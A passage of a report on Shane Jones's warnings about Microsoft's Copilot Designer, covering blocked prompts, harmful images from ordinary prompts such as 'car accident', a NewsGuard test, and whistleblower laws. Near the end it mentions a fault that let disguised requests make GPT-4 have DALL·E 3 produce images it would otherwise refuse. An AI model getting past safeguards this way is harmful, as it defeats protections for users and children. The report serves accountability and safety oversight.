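Anyone who entered a blocked phrase also got a notice that further violations "may lead to automatic suspension of your access", an odd warning for a political phrase as ordinary as "pro choice". Jones had complained that the tool produced images of demons in response to that phrase, and Microsoft blocked it. Such a block is quick to add because it requires no change to the model, but it also stopped people on both sides of the abortion debate from using those words to make a poster.

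Microsoft had used the same remedy in this tool before Jones wrote any of his letters. In November 2023 it blocked certain terms after users made offensive pictures that infringed Disney's rights, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). Four months later, CNBC could still use the tool to make a picture of Disney's Elsa in front of wrecked buildings.

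The prompt "car accident" also still worked. Neowin, citing CNBC, mentioned pictures of bodies with "mutated faces". Microsoft could not reasonably have blocked this phrase, because people have ordinary reasons to ask for a picture of a crash. The quick fix therefore did not work for Jones's main example.

Microsoft told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place" to strengthen its filters and reduce misuse. It did not mention Jones in the statement or credit him with these changes, though it had said on March 6 that it appreciated his effort in testing its technology.

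The press coverage very likely prompted Microsoft's changes, given their timing. Jones had told colleagues about the "pro choice" pictures on February 14, and CNBC's journalists could still produce similar ones in March. Microsoft blocked the phrase within two days of CNBC's story.

### Withdrawal, warnings and the age rating

Jones mainly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safe. According to AIWI, the company never did. AIWI's summary of the case also says that users can no longer make pictures in the ways he reported, but further down the same page it says only that "some users" could no longer do so, which fits CNBC's findings better. In a newsletter, AIWI wrote that his public escalation "led to product safety updates". AIWI's interpretation is reasonable, but it campaigns for whistleblowers and did not ask the companies.

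The suspension notice did not meet Jones's request for a warning about what the tool might produce, because it appeared only after the filter had blocked a prompt, and it was about the user's conduct. A child who typed "car accident" would not have seen it.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in May 2024, describes two other disclosures, labels on AI-generated pictures and notices telling users that AI output might contain inaccuracies. Both are useful, but neither warns parents that a harmless prompt may return a sexual picture.

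There is no public evidence that Microsoft changed the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". This was probably the easiest of his requests to meet, because Microsoft could have raised the rating without changing the model or the filters. Parents would have seen the new rating before their children installed the app.

### The NewsGuard test

Microsoft did publish one measurement of how often its image generator failed. The transparency report covers an outside test of Microsoft Designer by NewsGuard, an organization of journalists that rates news sources. Open MIC, which files shareholder proposals on AI with other investors, summarized the result as a fall in "harmful content" from 12 percent of test scenarios to 3.6 percent. The test did not measure the problems Jones had warned about.

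NewsGuard asked Designer for pictures that supported well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Designer made 275 pictures, and 33 of them (12 percent) contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its prompt blocking, content filters and the system's standing instructions. It reran the prompts itself and reported that 3.6 percent of the pictures were problematic.

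The first figure is more informative because outsiders wrote the prompts and Microsoft had not yet adjusted the tool to deal with them. For the second round, Microsoft says it entered the prompts "which had previously resulted in problematic content". Some of these would have passed on a second try by chance, even if Microsoft had changed nothing. The company had also had a chance to adjust the tool for those prompts, so new ones would have been a harder test.

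It is also unclear what the 3.6 percent is a percentage of. Ten of the original 275 pictures would be 3.6 percent, but no whole number of pictures out of 33 gives that figure. Microsoft may have counted the remaining failures against the original total, or it may have made a different number of pictures the second time. The improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

Either way, the figures do not measure how often an ordinary prompt produced a sexualized or violent picture. Someone who asks for an image to support a false election story is trying to get something the tool should refuse, while Jones's strongest example was a request for a picture of a car accident. Microsoft did not date the test, so it may have come before or after his March letters, and the company's account does not mention him.

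The test shows that Microsoft could count failures and publish the result. Elsewhere in the report, the company says it has metrics for how likely an application is to produce violent or sexual content, but its account of the Designer test gives no such figure. Open MIC complained of a similar gap, arguing that Microsoft must have some data on how often attempts to get around safeguards succeed and had chosen not to include it.

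### The board and the reporting system

No findings from the three inquiries that Jones requested from the board are public. It is not known whether the board looked into the matter privately.

Some shareholders were also pressing Microsoft to disclose more about AI. Open MIC and its partners had proposed that the company report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and what it was doing about them. The proposal received just over 21 percent of votes in December 2023, and the group filed it again in July 2024 after deciding that the transparency report fell short. This campaign began before Jones wrote to the board and did not concern his pictures.

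It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the tracked reporting system Jones wanted. In the transparency report, the company wrote that its management of AI risks includes feedback channels and incident response processes, but this description is too general to show whether an employee could follow a report from start to finish.

The report gives more detail about another internal program, Sensitive Uses, which received 300 submissions in 2023. Employees must submit AI uses that could have serious consequences for people, including significant psychological injury. Jones might have argued that pictures of children with rifles qualified, since he thought such images harmed children. But the program advises teams on the risks of what they are building, and a finished product that keeps producing faulty pictures needs something more like a process for reporting and fixing faults.

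Microsoft also said in the report that 99 percent of employees had completed a training module on responsible AI by the end of 2023. Jones was very probably one of them, and the trouble he still had in reporting problems supports his request for a review of the training. Microsoft added that its AI Red Team had recently begun to look at risks involving users who were not trying to make the system fail. The "car accident" pictures are a clear example of such a risk, though no evidence connects the change to Jones.

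### A government channel and protection from retaliation

In January 2024, Jones asked lawmakers for a government system for reporting AI risks and for assurance that employees could raise concerns without retaliation. California has since legislated on the second issue with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to AIWI, it was the first state law to include whistleblower protections for AI. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

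California's SB 53 would probably not have helped Jones, even if it had existed in 2024. It protects employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jones tested the image generator in his own time. The employee must also be reporting either a breach of the law itself or a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The pictures, though disturbing, came nowhere near that threshold. Jones also worked for a company based in Washington State, so he might have had trouble relying on a California statute.

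The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fit his case better, but AIWI still described it as "proposed" in 2026. The bill, introduced in 2025, would protect employees whether or not their job includes testing AI. It would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety or health, and of violations of federal law. Jones had called the images a public safety risk from the start, but he would still have had to show that he reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, and he had no documented case of a child being harmed.

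The bill also focuses on reports to regulators, Congress and an employee's own superiors. His letters to the FTC and the senators would fit that description. His public LinkedIn post, the only thing Microsoft is known to have made him withdraw, probably would not.

The government reporting channel is still only a proposal. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a central office to receive and investigate reports from across the AI industry. They studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, most outside the technology industry, and found that between 57 and 67 percent had suffered retaliation and more than 40 percent had worried about it. Famous cases may involve more retaliation than typical ones, but the figures suggest that Jones had good reason to ask for protection.

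The proposed office would deal mainly with companies that break AI regulations. Jones did not accuse Microsoft of breaking any, and much of what he wanted to report concerned problems with the product itself. The office might therefore have turned him away, as Microsoft's security staff had done in December 2023.

AIWI does not credit Jones with any influence on legislation. It says that two of the six named whistleblowers whose cases it has published had a significant effect on new laws: Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. AIWI links Kokotajlo's case to SB 53.

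### Jones after the letters

Jones kept his job at Microsoft, according to AIWI, which describes him as a principal software engineering manager who still tests AI products in his spare time. AIWI's overview of whistleblower cases, last updated in March 2026, also lists him as working there. He is the only one of the six still employed by the company he raised concerns about. There is no later public report of his employment, and his staying does not show how Microsoft treated him.

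His dealings with OpenAI improved. AIWI says the company met with him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for finding another fault. The fault let users disguise a request so that GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, would have DALL·E 3 make a picture it would have refused if asked in plain English. Jones replied that OpenAI valued the work of independent researchers and had taken his feedback into account.

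This time OpenAI accepted that he had found a way past its safeguards. It had said that the fault he reported in 2023 did not bypass its safety systems. AIWI does not connect the two faults, so OpenAI's thanks for the later report do not show who was right about the earlier one.
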